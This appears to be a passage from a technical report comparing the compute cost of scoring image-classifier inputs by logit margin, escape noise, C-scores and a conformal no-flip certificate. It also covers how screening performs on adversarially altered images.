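APEX avoids retraining by adding noise inside a single trained model, but it needs many passes through that model. Testing 10,000 images with 1,000 runs at each of ten noise levels takes 100 million passes. Ren and colleagues used only 100 runs per image on ImageNet to save computation, which makes the result less precise. Suppose a label has a 55% chance of appearing in each run at some noise level, so the image has not yet reached its escape noise. With 100 runs, there is about an 18% chance that the label appears in at most half of them, which makes the escape noise look too low. With 1,000 runs, the chance is about 0.1%.

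Training can also be measured in forward passes. Each of Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 models trained on 35,000 images for 160 rounds, which is equivalent to about 17 million forward passes. Each round took about 90 seconds, so one model took four hours. The table uses this speed to convert passes into time.

| Measure | Forward passes or equivalent | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 10,000 | 9 seconds |
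| Label consistency, six changes | 70,000 | 1 minute |
| Adversarial distance by optimisation | 3 to 30 million | 43 minutes to 7 hours |
| Label consistency, 3,000 copies | 30 million | 7 hours |
| Escape noise, ten levels | 100 million | 24 hours |
| C-score from 512 models | 8.6 billion | 2,000 hours |

These times are for a ResNet-50 processing small images on a Tesla P100, an old GPU. Newer hardware would be much faster, but the ratios between the times should be similar.

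Human time can matter more than computing time. If a person needs five seconds to judge an image, two judgements for each of 10,000 images take about 28 hours. The C-score needs a true label for each new image, which would take about 14 hours at the same speed.

Scoring a new image by kernel density on pixels takes little computation. Comparing it with 50,000 CIFAR images of 3,072 values each takes about 154 million subtractions, which is less arithmetic than one pass through a ResNet-50. Scoring a whole dataset against itself takes more computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size. Jiang and colleagues' method fills a table of 2.5 billion distances for 50,000 images.

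### Reducing the cost of retraining

Retraining takes much more compute as the images and dataset get larger. At the speeds Feldman and Zhang report, training 4,000 models on MNIST took about 230 GPU-hours. They trained only 2,000 models on ImageNet, but each used eight GPUs for about 50 hours, for a total of about 800,000 GPU-hours.

For CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 models at each of nine training-set sizes, or 18,000 in total. For ImageNet, they trained 2,000 models at a single size. They later found that far fewer would have been enough on CIFAR-10. With 64 models per size, or 576 in total, the scores correlated well with those from a separate, much larger group of models. With a single training-set size, 512 models gave a correlation above 0.95.

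Smaller networks reduce computing time further. A round of training on CIFAR-100 took 17 seconds with ResNet-18 and 90 seconds with ResNet-50. The choice of network had only a modest effect on the ranking in Jiang and colleagues' tests, where C-scores from four convolutional networks had rank correlations above 0.91 on CIFAR-10.

Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer, which made training 720 times faster but missed nearly all the memorised images. At that speed, training 4,000 models would take about 22 GPU-hours.

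Once the models exist, scoring new images takes little extra computation. Running 10,000 more images through 512 models takes about 5 million passes, or just over an hour. Label consistency with 3,000 copies takes 30 million passes for the same number of images, but when training is included, the 512 models would take less computation overall only after about 3.5 million images. Jiang and colleagues have released C-scores and model checkpoints for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so testers who use these datasets may not need to train any models.

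A tester with only a few important failures can manage with about 20 models, which would take about 80 GPU-hours to train on CIFAR-100.

### The no-flip certificate

Kalita and Singh propose a cheaper way to establish that an image's label is stable under their six mild changes. It uses their result that a change can alter a label only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the length of the logit displacement. Measuring the displacement normally requires altered copies of the image. The certificate instead estimates how large displacements usually are from other images:

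1. Take n unlabelled calibration images and run the classifier on each image and its six altered copies.
2. For each image, compute R = √2 × (length of the longest of its six logit displacements).
3. Choose an error level β and sort the values of R from smallest to largest. The threshold is the value in position (n + 1) × (1 − β), rounded up.
4. Run the classifier once on a new image and certify it if its logit margin is above the threshold.

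With 1,000 calibration images and a β of 0.05, the threshold is the 951st smallest value. Calibration takes 7,000 passes and certification takes one per image, so certifying 10,000 images takes 17,000 passes in total instead of 70,000.

The method guarantees a probability of at most β that an image is certified and any of the six changes alters its label. If a certified image changes label, its R is at least as large as its margin, and therefore above the threshold. When the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new R is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. It is above the 951st calibration value in at most 50 of those places, so the probability is at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%.

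The 5% limit applies to the share of all images that are certified and change label, not to the share of certified images that change label. Across 84 runs, the method certified an average of 23.2% of images at this level, so the guarantee would still hold if about 22% of those changed label. On CIFAR-10, the method certified only 1.2% of images for convolutional networks, so the guarantee would hold even if all of them changed label. In the measured results, an average of only 0.02% of all images were certified and changed label, and the worst run had 0.3%.

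Exchangeability holds if all the images are independent draws from the same distribution. A carmaker could so calibrate the threshold on unlabelled frames from the road, but would have to recalibrate if conditions changed. Kalita and Singh calibrated a threshold on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on corrupted ones. It certified at most 0.8% of the corrupted images, and none of those changed label, but the guarantee doesn't cover a shift from clean to corrupted images.

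It doesn't cover attacked images either, because an attacker chooses them. Kalita and Singh did not test the certificate on attacked images, which may be easy to certify even when they are misclassified. Their attacks tended to raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, and a larger margin makes an image easier to certify.

The certificate also doesn't show whether a label is correct or an image is typical. Certified images were classified correctly 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the others, but that is because large margins tend to accompany correct labels. The method would certify a very rare input far from the decision boundary, such as the input 8 in the example with two Gaussian classes.

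### Screening with a cheap score

A tester can use a fast score to decide which inputs need a slower one. For example, the tester could compute the logit margin of all 10,000 images, then run the model on 3,000 noisy copies of each of the 2,000 images with the smallest margins. This takes about 6 million passes, instead of the 30 million needed to test noisy copies of every image. It works if the tester rarely skips an image that the slower score would flag.

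The margin is a sensible way to screen ordinary images for label consistency. In convolutional networks, Kalita and Singh found almost no correlation (−0.02) between an image's margin and the size of its logit displacement. Logits therefore don't tend to move further for images with large margins, and most label changes occur among images with small margins.

The certificate can also serve as a screen, but only if it certifies enough images to save more passes than calibration uses. Each certified image saves six passes, so with 7,000 calibration passes and 10,000 images to score, it must certify more than about 12% of the images to reduce the total. For transformers on STL-10, the method certified 63.5% of images, which would reduce the total from 70,000 passes to about 39,000. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, it certified 1.2%, which would raise the total to about 76,000.

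Scores that take little compute can also find accidental errors. Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training images, then ranked all the images by how quickly a network learned them. This ranking requires only one training run, and over 95% of the lowest-ranked quarter had random labels, though nobody had chosen those labels to mislead the score.

Screening can fail badly when someone has deliberately altered some of the images. Suppose attackers have altered 100 of 10,000 images, and the tester sends the 2,000 with the lowest softmax confidence to a detector that needs more computation. Under Kalita and Singh's strongest standard attack, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.023, so a random clean image had higher confidence than a random attacked one only 2.3% of the time. An attacked image among the 2,000 must have lower confidence than about 80% of the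 clean images. At that AUROC, at most 0.023 / 0.8, or about 3%, of the attacked images can reach the detector, which is about 3 of the 100.

The compute-intensive detector would therefore receive at most about three of the 100 attacked images, and even a perfect detector would miss the other 97. A random sample of 2,000 images would include about 20 of them. Sending the images classified with the most confidence instead would work only until attackers adapted.

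A random check of the images that the screen cleared is harder to evade. If the tester sends 300 of the remaining 8,000 images to the detector, the sample has about a 97% chance of including at least one attacked image. On average it would contain only three or four of the 97 attacked images, so the tester would still have to run the detector on the other 7,700 images to find the rest.
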